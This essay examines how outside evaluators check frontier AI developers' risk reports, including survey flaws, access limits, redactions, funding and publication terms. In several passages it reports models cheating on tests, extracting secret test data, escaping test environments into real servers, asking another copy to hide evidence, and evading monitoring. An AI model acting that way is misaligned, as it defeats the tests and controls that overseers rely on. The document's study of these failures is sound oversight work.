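An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the published version lists nine minor and three significant ones. At least 11 of the original 23 were therefore dropped, and probably more, since some of the final 12 were new. Anthropic had revised its report in response to many of the issues and answered others in conversation or in writing. The count may have fallen because the report improved, because METR learned more, or because two months of discussion made the reviewers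 more lenient. Readers can't tell how much each contributed, because they have only the final version of the review.

### Sixteen employees and one missing answer

By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that the tests could no longer establish a useful upper limit on its abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey instead, asking 16 staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic stated in its sabotage risk report for the model that none of them thought it could.

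Five of them had at first answered differently. According to the system card, three had thought it likely and two had thought it already possible. In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) objected that "0 of 16" somewhat overstated the result, because the five changed their answers only after Anthropic followed up with them. METR rated this a minor issue.

In fact only four of the five had changed their answers. The fifth never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted that person as a "no" because he or she "was clearly answering something different". In March, METR had repeated Anthropic's account of the survey. It learned of the miscount only when it reviewed the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which used the same survey. METR then rated the miscount a significant issue.

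METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that the survey's design was a bigger problem than the miscount. Counting the missing answer correctly would still leave 15 of 16 people on Anthropic's side, but the most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Fifteen people who each thought the chance was 40% would have produced the same result as 15 who thought it was zero. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%.

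Anthropic had also followed up only with the people whose answers implied a higher risk. If two of the other 11 had misunderstood the question as well, nobody would have found out. The financial auditors who scrutinised a crude test more closely when it disagreed with the bank made a similar mistake. METR had seen only summaries of the follow-up conversations. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but noted that people may find it harder to give an alarming answer in conversation than on a form.

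The form may also have influenced the answers. It described the survey to staff as one of the main inputs to a decision about the model's danger level, and the table containing the crucial question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might bias people towards underrating the model. It also doubted that people can judge how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools were making them faster.

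### Agreeing with the conclusion and rejecting the argument

METR nevertheless agreed that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It agreed because of its own evaluations of the model and because, after months of public use, there were no credible reports that anyone had used the model to automate a dangerous field of research.

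This is a reasonable way to handle a weak argument for a conclusion that is probably true. But a reader who sees only that METR agreed might give Anthropic's survey too much credit. Evidence from months of public use also comes too late to help a developer decide whether to release a model. Before the release, METR would have had its own tests, whatever Anthropic chose to share, and a survey it considered inadequate.

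In its March review, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It added that it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without major incidents.

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic had found the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, while gathering transcripts to share with METR in August, the company discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case.

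The fourth case happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. It occurred in a test rather than in public use, so it doesn't contradict what METR wrote in March. But it had already happened when METR was reassured by the lack of major incidents, and neither METR nor Anthropic knew about it. In its 2025 review, METR had advised Anthropic to put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents if it wanted to cite their absence as evidence.

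Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, which turned up the same four cases and no others of similar severity. This is much stronger evidence than the first search provided, but it still depends on how well Anthropic's own model detects misbehaviour by other versions of itself.

### What the earlier versions of a review show

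METR published two versions of each of its spring 2026 reviews. One covered Anthropic's report as METR first received it, and the other took revisions into account. METR recommends the original versions. Comparing the two versions lets outsiders see what a developer fixed.

For the sabotage report, Anthropic's revisions removed two significant issues and six minor ones, along with one that private correspondence had already settled. Most of these concerned the argument. In several places, METR had objected that Anthropic didn't spell out its reasoning or didn't explain what abilities a model would need for sabotage. A developer can fix such explanations in three weeks much more easily than it can produce new evidence, and METR's two main objections remained. It thought that the alignment assessment (Anthropic's tests for harmful goals) might have missed problems because the model could often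 recognise a test, and that the report offered little evidence of what the model couldn't do.

The difference between the two versions of the other review is smaller and odder. In the original, METR found a significant issue with how Anthropic presented its evidence, but in the update it found none, although the survey was the same. METR wrote the update before Anthropic corrected the presentation, expecting that it would. METR concluded in both versions that the evidence was inadequate. If it had published only the update, readers of its main findings wouldn't have known that the presentation had been a problem.

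Anthropic's private answers also changed METR's opinion in the March review. METR had worried that Anthropic might be training its model in environments that rewarded seeking power. Anthropic sent more details of its automated scan for such rewards, which had failed on 4% of the environments, and said staff had done a basic check of those by hand. METR then downgraded the issue from significant to minor. It dropped another issue after Anthropic wrote that, on one test, the model did generally mention its cheating in its reasoning. METR apparently accepted both answers without repeating the checks.

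Other private answers made METR more worried. After learning how Anthropic had changed the model's training, METR was less reassured by the previous model's good behaviour. Anthropic also admitted problems with its experiments on SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention, and said that the model's true score was probably lower than the published one. This admission made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to deceive, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors.

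Much of the rest of METR's doubt came from its own tests. While measuring time horizons, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because the set-ups and methods of detecting cheating differed. Preliminary tests also suggested that Opus 4.5 could sometimes evade monitoring when its written reasoning was turned off. METR ended up "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's assessment.

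### Which conclusions rest on whose evidence

METR has relied heavily on developers' evidence in several of its own evaluations too, partly because models have become too capable for its tests. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't find an upper limit to what the model could do. The results and a little extra evidence from Anthropic were consistent with steady progress. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

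By September the balance had shifted further. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on background knowledge and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also ran a few tests of its own. When a test is too easy to distinguish a strong model from a stronger one, even a sceptical evaluator has to use other evidence. Judging by these two cases, a shortage of hard tests can make an evaluator dependent on the developer even if its trust in the company hasn't changed.

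In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the main problem was that the model cheated. In one task it hid code in its interim submissions to extract information about the secret tests. In another it found hidden source code that revealed the answer. METR saw this behaviour itself, but relied partly on OpenAI's word for its conclusion about the model's abilities.

METR also took some reassurance from OpenAI's reports of incidents inside the company, which included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR reasoned that a company that catches and reports such incidents would probably catch worse ones. The unfavourable reports do make it less likely that OpenAI was passing on only good news. But METR couldn't know how many incidents OpenAI had missed, and it pointed out that a future model with fewer visible faults might just be better at evading detection. It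 thought a traditional evaluation before release couldn't settle this, because doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

METR (2026) tried to assess whether using Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR had 10 business days and used five tasks. Such tests are directly relevant to the first question but much less informative about the second, which is about the company's past work.

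Anthropic states in its system card for Opus 5.5 that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI, and that external testing was "consistent with this determination". If that refers to METR's evaluation, the wording is accurate but weak. METR had said its work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold. A result can be consistent with Anthropic's claim and still give almost no reason to believe it, if the result would have been about as likely had AI doubled the pace.

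In November, METR (2026) was more explicit about its sources. It judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above an earlier model, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers. It based this judgement primarily on one task (a version of a competition to train a small language model quickly), Anthropic's questionnaire answers, and an interview with a researcher. The table lists the evidence METR had in each case.

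| Model | What METR was judging | METR's own tests | What Anthropic or OpenAI supplied, besides access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Whether it could automate long research projects | 38 hard software tasks, which set no upper limit | A little extra evidence about its abilities |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Whether it was far beyond other models | Time-horizon tasks, with no robust estimate | Benchmark scores, questionnaire answers, incident reports |
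| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Its ability to do AI research | A small number of tasks | 212 benchmark scores, questionnaire answers, an interview |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Whether it was a large step above Fable 5.1 | Mainly one task | Questionnaire answers, an interview |

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In METR's closest look at a single developer, its staff spent 11 weeks from August to October 2026 examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the staff interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed training compute, staffing data, employee surveys, and the performance of released and unreleased models.

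METR concluded, mainly from a combined index of benchmark scores, that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the central estimate at 1.9 times the previous pace (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

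Almost all of this evidence came from Anthropic, and METR analysed it. METR had little choice but to rely on the company's evidence, because testing a model doesn't reveal how fast a company is working. Internal records are still better evidence than answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic presumably kept most of them for its own use, so it had less reason to distort them than figures it prepared for outsiders. METR's most uncertain estimate, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, required judgement about what would have happened without AI.

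METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the analysis. They know METR's conclusions but have to take much of the reasoning on trust, as METR usually has to do with developers.

The extra access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In its public August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of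 the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration factor of 1.97.

The public sentence was true if the real figure was 1.97, but readers couldn't tell from it how close the figure was to two. One number just under a limit isn't suspicious in itself, unlike the hundreds of convenient pollution readings in Gujarat. Still, an evaluator who had read only the public version couldn't have known there was anything to ask about.

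METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which draws on the same visit, agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Rough arithmetic suggests why the two sides could differ without either making an obvious mistake. If progress was 1.9 times as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast, which is below two. At the top of the confidence interval, the same calculation gives about 2.4. The two sides may mostly disagree about how much weight to give the upper part of the range.

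A second METR review of the same August report was based on much less evidence. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. It is easy to confuse with the other review, which came out 16 days later, but for that one METR spent 11 weeks with the company's data.

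In October 2025, and in March, May and November 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk it was reviewing was low. A reviewer who accepted every developer's conclusion without reading the report would have reached the same overall verdicts. METR's detailed objections show that it examined the reports closely, but not whether it would have rejected a false conclusion, because nobody knows whether it has faced one.

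### Reported scores and independent ones

The most direct way to check a developer's score is to run the same test again. In the best-known case, OpenAI reported in December 2024 that its o3 model could solve more than 25% of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, Epoch AI, the research group that built the benchmark, tested the released version of o3 and got about 10%.

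OpenAI and Epoch ran different tests. OpenAI had used an earlier version of the model and a great deal of computing power, and Epoch used an updated set of problems. The gap between their results looks like a large exaggeration, but it reflects these differences as well as any bias in OpenAI's figure, so it is nearly useless as a measure of how far to discount a developer's numbers. It was still a serious matter for customers, who couldn't buy the performance OpenAI had announced.

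The o3 figure is an even poorer guide to safety tests, because a developer gains from a high score in mathematics but usually from a low score on a safety test, such as one of whether its model can deceive people. Two of the errors that came up in METR's reviews made models look more dangerous than they were. Anthropic's SHADE-Arena score was probably too high, as were OpenAI's first scores on the faulty biology test for gpt-oss-120b. The missing survey answer favoured Anthropic, though carelessness could explain all three errors.

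METR mostly runs its own tasks, so its reports contain few direct comparisons with developers' scores. The October assessment came closest, by comparing Anthropic's progress with that of other companies. When METR included models from all developers in its index, the estimated acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offered two explanations. The other companies may tune their models more closely to public benchmarks, which would make the 1.4 figure misleading. Or Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was and the 1.9 figure misleading. An independent rerun of Anthropic's older models, with the same prompts, tools and computing budget as the new ones, would help show which explanation is right.

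## How terms of access and payment shape AI evaluators' reports

An evaluator can read a developer's evidence sceptically and still publish a report that favours the developer. Before the work starts, the two sides agree on what the evaluator may see, how long it has, what it may publish and who pays. These terms can change a report, for example by keeping a finding out of it. They can also give the developer power over reports, even if it never uses that power. Contracts and public complaints give plenty of evidence that developers have this power. There is much less evidence that the terms have changed reports, and most of it comes from METR's account of its own work.

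### What METR left out

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

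METR also listed the concessions it had made. A company could leave the exercise without any public announcement until it approved the use of its information. Companies could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR explained that its work depends on good relationships with the companies.

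The terms, and METR's wish to keep a good relationship with the companies, changed METR's report. Redactions removed some details that supported its main claims, and METR held back some criticism. METR still stands by its claims and conclusions. The redactions give little reason to doubt them, because a conclusion can remain true when some of the evidence for it is removed, even if it becomes less convincing. The missing criticisms are harder to judge. A careful writer would drop any weak and marginal claim, but METR didn't say whether it also dropped weak and marginal claims that flattered the companies. If it kept those, the report leans slightly in the companies' favour.

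METR's main conclusion was that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not to make them very hard to stop. The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements that had required it to submit certain reports for approval. The companies received a draft a week before publication, for information only, and METR made minor edits to correct details or add information in response to their comments.

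Letting companies leave silently could mislead readers about the industry even if every published finding is accurate. If 20% of companies received alarming private reports, and half of those companies then left while all the others stayed, only about 11% of the companies in the public report would have had alarming results. METR named four participants, but readers can't tell whether any others took part and left. The option to leave could also influence evaluators when no company uses it, because an evaluator who knows that a company can leave has a reason not to provoke it.

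A reader commented under METR's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation, which was probably true in May. METR wrote that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability, and it wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose in future assessments.

### Too little time, or the wrong version

Developers can also influence a result through the timetable. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI stated that outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final release candidates. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported that METR, one of those assessors, complained of having relatively little time to test o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. Both accounts of the access can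 be true, since an early version is of limited use to an evaluator who has only a few days to test it.

METR expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. A low score on a dangerous ability makes a model look safe, so a tight schedule can favour the developer even if no one intends it or alters the report.

Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that even a long test may come too late. Until recently, evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. But a misaligned model could do serious harm inside the company long before then, and much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which outsiders can't examine by testing the model. Apollo cites an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging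 Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it.

The UK AI Security Institute found a serious weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks, and OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute was then unable to verify that the final safeguards worked. OpenAI responded that its own campaigns with external testers had confirmed that these safeguards blocked every verified high-severity case.

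Blocking the known cases is weaker evidence that a fix is sound than a new search that finds nothing, because a developer can fix the cases an evaluator reported and leave the underlying weakness. Suppose a fix has a 70% chance of being sound. If an unsound fix would still block all the known cases 80% of the time, passing that test raises the chance that the fix is sound to only 74%. If a new search by the institute would miss the remaining weakness 30% of the time, finding nothing would raise the chance to 89%. OpenAI's testers may also have looked for new cases, but outsiders had to rely on the company's account of the result.

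Transformer acknowledged that the new safeguards might be robust and that OpenAI also monitors requests and bans suspicious users, and it did not argue that GPT-5.5 was dangerous. There is also no sign that OpenAI altered the institute's findings, since outsiders learned about both the weakness and the missing check. But the institute couldn't reach the conclusion that mattered most for the release, and the cause may have been just a tight launch schedule.

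### Who pays

METR relies on donations and says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. The UK AI Security Institute is among its supporters, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. Its conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing the rest in its reports on companies.

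OpenAI offers compensation to all its outside assessors, though some decline it. The company may pay them directly, cover their costs of using its models, or both. It says payment never depends on an assessment's results.

The contrast is smaller than it seems because OpenAI counts free use of its models as compensation, and METR accepts a lot of it. METR uses free tokens (the units in which companies meter the use of a model) for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. If a company stopped supplying them, much of METR's other work would become more expensive. METR discloses this, but it is not fully financially independent of developers even though it refuses payment.

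Paying evaluators the same amount whatever they find removes the most direct incentive to please a developer, but they still have an incentive to please it to get the next contract. A developer that chooses its evaluators can give the next job to a more lenient one, as factories in Gujarat could when they chose their own auditors. Donors may have preferences too. An organisation whose mission is to warn of losing control of AI could find it easier to raise money after an alarming report than after an unremarkable one.

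Nobody seems to have compared paid and unpaid evaluators on the same model, so it isn't known whether payment has changed any AI evaluator's findings.

### Who may publish

OpenAI's 2025 account of its external testing includes excerpts from its contracts. Under these, an evaluator may use its work in non-commercial research publications only after OpenAI has reviewed and approved them in writing. OpenAI says it does this to protect confidential information and ensure accuracy, but the clause it printed does not limit OpenAI to those grounds.

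The excerpts also define confidential information broadly enough to cover the evaluator's own work product and the terms of the contract, so an evaluator would need permission even to tell readers what it had agreed to. One excerpt lifts most restrictions after two years, except those on trade secrets, but by then few people will still be deciding whether to trust the model that was evaluated.

OpenAI points to reports that METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular published after such reviews. These show that OpenAI does approve outside reports, but not what the drafts looked like. No evaluator seems to have complained in public that OpenAI refused approval or asked for a softer conclusion. But evaluators under a contract like this one aren't free to complain, so complaints would be rare whether or not OpenAI interfered, and their absence is almost no evidence either way.

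In September 2026, OpenAI published a list of four areas for outside safety assessors to test, along with seven principles. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that one principle gives the company time to fix problems before findings are published. Naming the four areas could also draw evaluators' attention away from other areas, as the misleading warning did in Luippold's experiment.

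Delaying publication can protect the public, and some evaluators offer to do it themselves. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, commits in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* to giving developers advance notice of serious flaws where this is likely to reduce harm. The policy treats security vulnerabilities, which criminals could exploit and a developer could fix, separately from broader flaws in a model's behaviour. This distinction is useful because publishing an unfixed vulnerability can help an attacker, while publishing a finding that a model often deceives its users mostly embarrasses the developer. A developer that can delay both kinds of finding for equally long has more control than security requires.

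### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on developers' staff being willing to talk to them. OpenAI asked METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and METR published a detailed report in late August 2026. By 1 October, OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the break-in, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

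OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it has not published the details, and it did not connect the dismissals with METR or Hugging Face.

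The three dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, only orally, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He wrote that talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor. In their joint letter, the three wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They also denied leaking to the press.

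Outsiders can't settle who is right. The three and OpenAI each have an interest in their own version, and only OpenAI has the evidence from its investigation. Even if Korbak's account is accurate, it doesn't show whether the company objected to his telling METR something unwelcome or to his sharing information that METR had no permission to see.

The dismissals came about a month after METR published its report on the break-in, so they can't have changed it, but they could affect later reports. The letter warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. OpenAI kept working with METR and signed a new agreement with it in November. The three also feared that news of the dismissals was making other staff afraid to speak. Nobody has measured this, but a modest effect could matter. In the earlier example, four interviews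 had a 6% chance of missing a problem that half of the relevant staff knew about. If fear keeps half of those people quiet, the chance rises to 32%.

### The November agreements

In September 2026, leaders of frontier AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators "employee-like" access to how they train, test and use their models. Apollo Research welcomed this in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), but warned that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave their findings little weight.

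On 16 November, OpenAI announced the first four agreements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with protocols on matters such as disputes, conflicts of interest and discussions with employees. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of the announcement. Some of the evaluators also published their own terms.

| Evaluator | What it is to examine | Main access | Limits on what the public will learn |
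|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, some researchers | OpenAI can request redactions, and must confirm employees' remarks that Apollo can't verify itself |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Models' internal states | Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
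| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | The first phase covers only one run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

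Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, which can also teach it to cheat. Evaluators with access to the training run and its checkpoints (versions of the model saved partway through training) can study how a bad habit developed, which they can't learn from the finished model alone. METR can set its own priorities and change its searches as it learns more, within the run and the agreed conditions.

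Goodfire seems to have the white-box access that Charnock and colleagues had not seen any outside evaluator try on a closed model by January. But its findings go first to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make models safer, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks more like contract work than an independent assessment. He also cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An evaluator that a developer might buy has a potential conflict of interest, though Goodfire's refusal is some evidence of independence.

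Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff for the pilot and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce may ask for more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish its requests and any that OpenAI refused.

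Some of these terms limit OpenAI's influence. Transluce has editorial control of its report and can tell readers if restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It can take a dispute past its contact at OpenAI to the company's executives, or directly to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the complete findings, including any findings that OpenAI withholds from the public.

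The ban on publishing results about internal-only models could easily be the most important restriction. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, and Apollo argues for embedded evaluation because some of the worst risks arise before release. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests worked well on released models and badly on the internal one, it could publish only the results for the released models, though the committee would know about the others.

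If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something important in conversation, Apollo's terms let it publish the information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Confirmation makes a casual remark more reliable, but OpenAI has more reason to confirm good news than bad. Apollo can reduce this problem by reporting that OpenAI declined to confirm something, which lets readers draw their own conclusions, like the buyers in Grossman's model. The terms also let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

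### Whether this is "employee-like" access

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Such a rule would discourage employees with complaints about the company from contacting Apollo.

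OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims under review. Mowshowitz sees the agreements as progress, since nobody forced OpenAI to sign them, but does not think they provide the access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September.

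The first public dispute came within three weeks. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo had announced that six of its staff would spend four months examining these questions: whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens in internal use, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it. In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026).

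OpenAI's announcement had divided Apollo's work into two stages and listed the access for the first, so the two sides may partly disagree about whether access will stay limited after that stage. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

Apollo had not yet published a report from the pilot, so the dispute is about what evidence it will have, not about changes to its conclusions. Outsiders probably heard about the dispute so soon because Apollo had insisted on the right to describe the conditions and limits of its work. If Meinke is right about the scope, Apollo can answer only part of its first question. If Apollo then reported no subversion, that would be almost no evidence about how OpenAI's models behave in internal use.

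## Predictions for AI assessments and how to test them

Contracts largely determine what evidence AI evaluators see, but not how well they judge it. Research on financial auditors suggests what a test of that judgement might find, although AI evaluators differ from auditors in ways that could strengthen, weaken or reverse the effects.

### What may not carry over from auditors

Auditors work to detailed written standards, but Brundage and colleagues describe the standards for AI assessment as nascent. Most evaluators with special access work under one-off contracts that the public can't read. Governments have begun to write shared guidance, such as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). Some of the work still addresses basic questions. The UK AI Security Institute lists a Canadian paper on what information evaluators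 should share and a French one on what to do first when time and access are short. With fewer rules, evaluators have more room to read weak evidence favourably, so their biases could be larger than auditors'. But they also don't have to fill in the forms that keep auditors busy checking management's inputs.

An auditor who misses a large error can face a lawsuit or a regulator's penalty, while an AI evaluator mainly risks its reputation. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors" that could hold evaluators to account. It isn't clear how much liability affects auditors' judgement, because it gives them a reason to work harder but also to produce paperwork that would look good in court.

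Auditors learn of some of their mistakes when a client corrects its accounts or an inspector reviews the audit file. An evaluator who wrongly calls a model safe may never find out if nobody uses the dangerous ability. AI evaluators could therefore learn less from experience than auditors do.

Other differences should help AI evaluators. Many can run their own tests, though this protects them only while the tests are hard enough to show what a model can do. Some take no fee from developers. Tech Policy Press published a proposal for AI companies to pay into a common assessment fund, on the grounds that philanthropy has helped to fill the funding gap but is unpredictable and too small. An evaluator with secure funding would still need developers' permission to see inside their companies.

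Some AI evaluators probably also start out more worried than auditors. An auditor usually expects the accounts to be roughly right, but someone who joined an evaluation group because they feared AI may expect trouble and find a reassuring result surprising.

If AI evaluators nevertheless resemble auditors, six predictions follow. To refute one, a study has to find the opposite effect or be precise enough to rule out any effect that matters, so a small study that finds nothing isn't enough. For finding errors, a gain of ten percentage points is a reasonable minimum for an effect that matters.

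### Prediction 1: evaluators who estimate first find more seeded errors

An experimenter gives two groups of evaluators the same background on a fictional model, including its predecessors' scores and a few transcripts. One group writes down the score they expect the model to get on a hacking test before reading the system card, while the other reads the card first and then estimates. Both groups end up with the same material and look for errors, including one the experimenter planted. The main measures are how many evaluators name the planted error and how many object to a version of the card without it.

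The prediction fails if the results rule out a ten-point gain in how often evaluators find the error. It also fails if estimating first makes evaluators object to sound cards so much more often that they are no better at telling sound cards from flawed ones.

Companies already use AI models as judges to score other models' work, and these judges seem to accept fewer wrong answers when they first answer the question themselves. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, cites a study in which a judge that could see the proposed answer accepted 72% of wrong answers, even though it reasoned step by step. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before seeing the proposed one, it accepted only 1.2%.

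Gozel's own experiment shows how this can go wrong. An AI system wrote short programs, and a search kept those that scored best on a combination of visible tests and a judge's opinion. On one task, 90 of 96 programs in the first run and 93 of 96 in the second scored well but failed hidden tests. When the judge wrote its own solution first, none did. On another task, the same change increased the number of such programs from 37 and 41 in the two runs to 50 and 75. The judge's own solution to that task was wrong, so programs that shared its mistake got high scores.

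Human evaluators' early estimates will often be wrong too. The auditors' estimates in Pike and colleagues' experiment were too low but still helped, because the gap between estimate and figure gave the auditors something to explain. Gozel's judge treated its own answer as the standard and rewarded whatever matched it. An evaluator who uses an estimate only to decide what to investigate should be safer, but might still accept a developer's figure without checking it if it matches a bad estimate. The experimenter should therefore record how accurate each estimate was and check whether the inaccurate ones did harm.

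### Prediction 2: a weak test looks stronger when it reports low risk

In this experiment, evaluators read a description of a crude test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon. Half learn that the model scored below the danger threshold, and half that it scored above. They rate the strength of the test from 1 to 7, as the auditors did in the bank experiment by Glover and colleagues. Two more groups do the same for a well-designed test, to show whether a score below the threshold raises the ratings of all evidence or mainly of weak evidence.

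The prediction fails if evaluators rate the crude test about equally whatever it reports, or rate it higher when the result is alarming.

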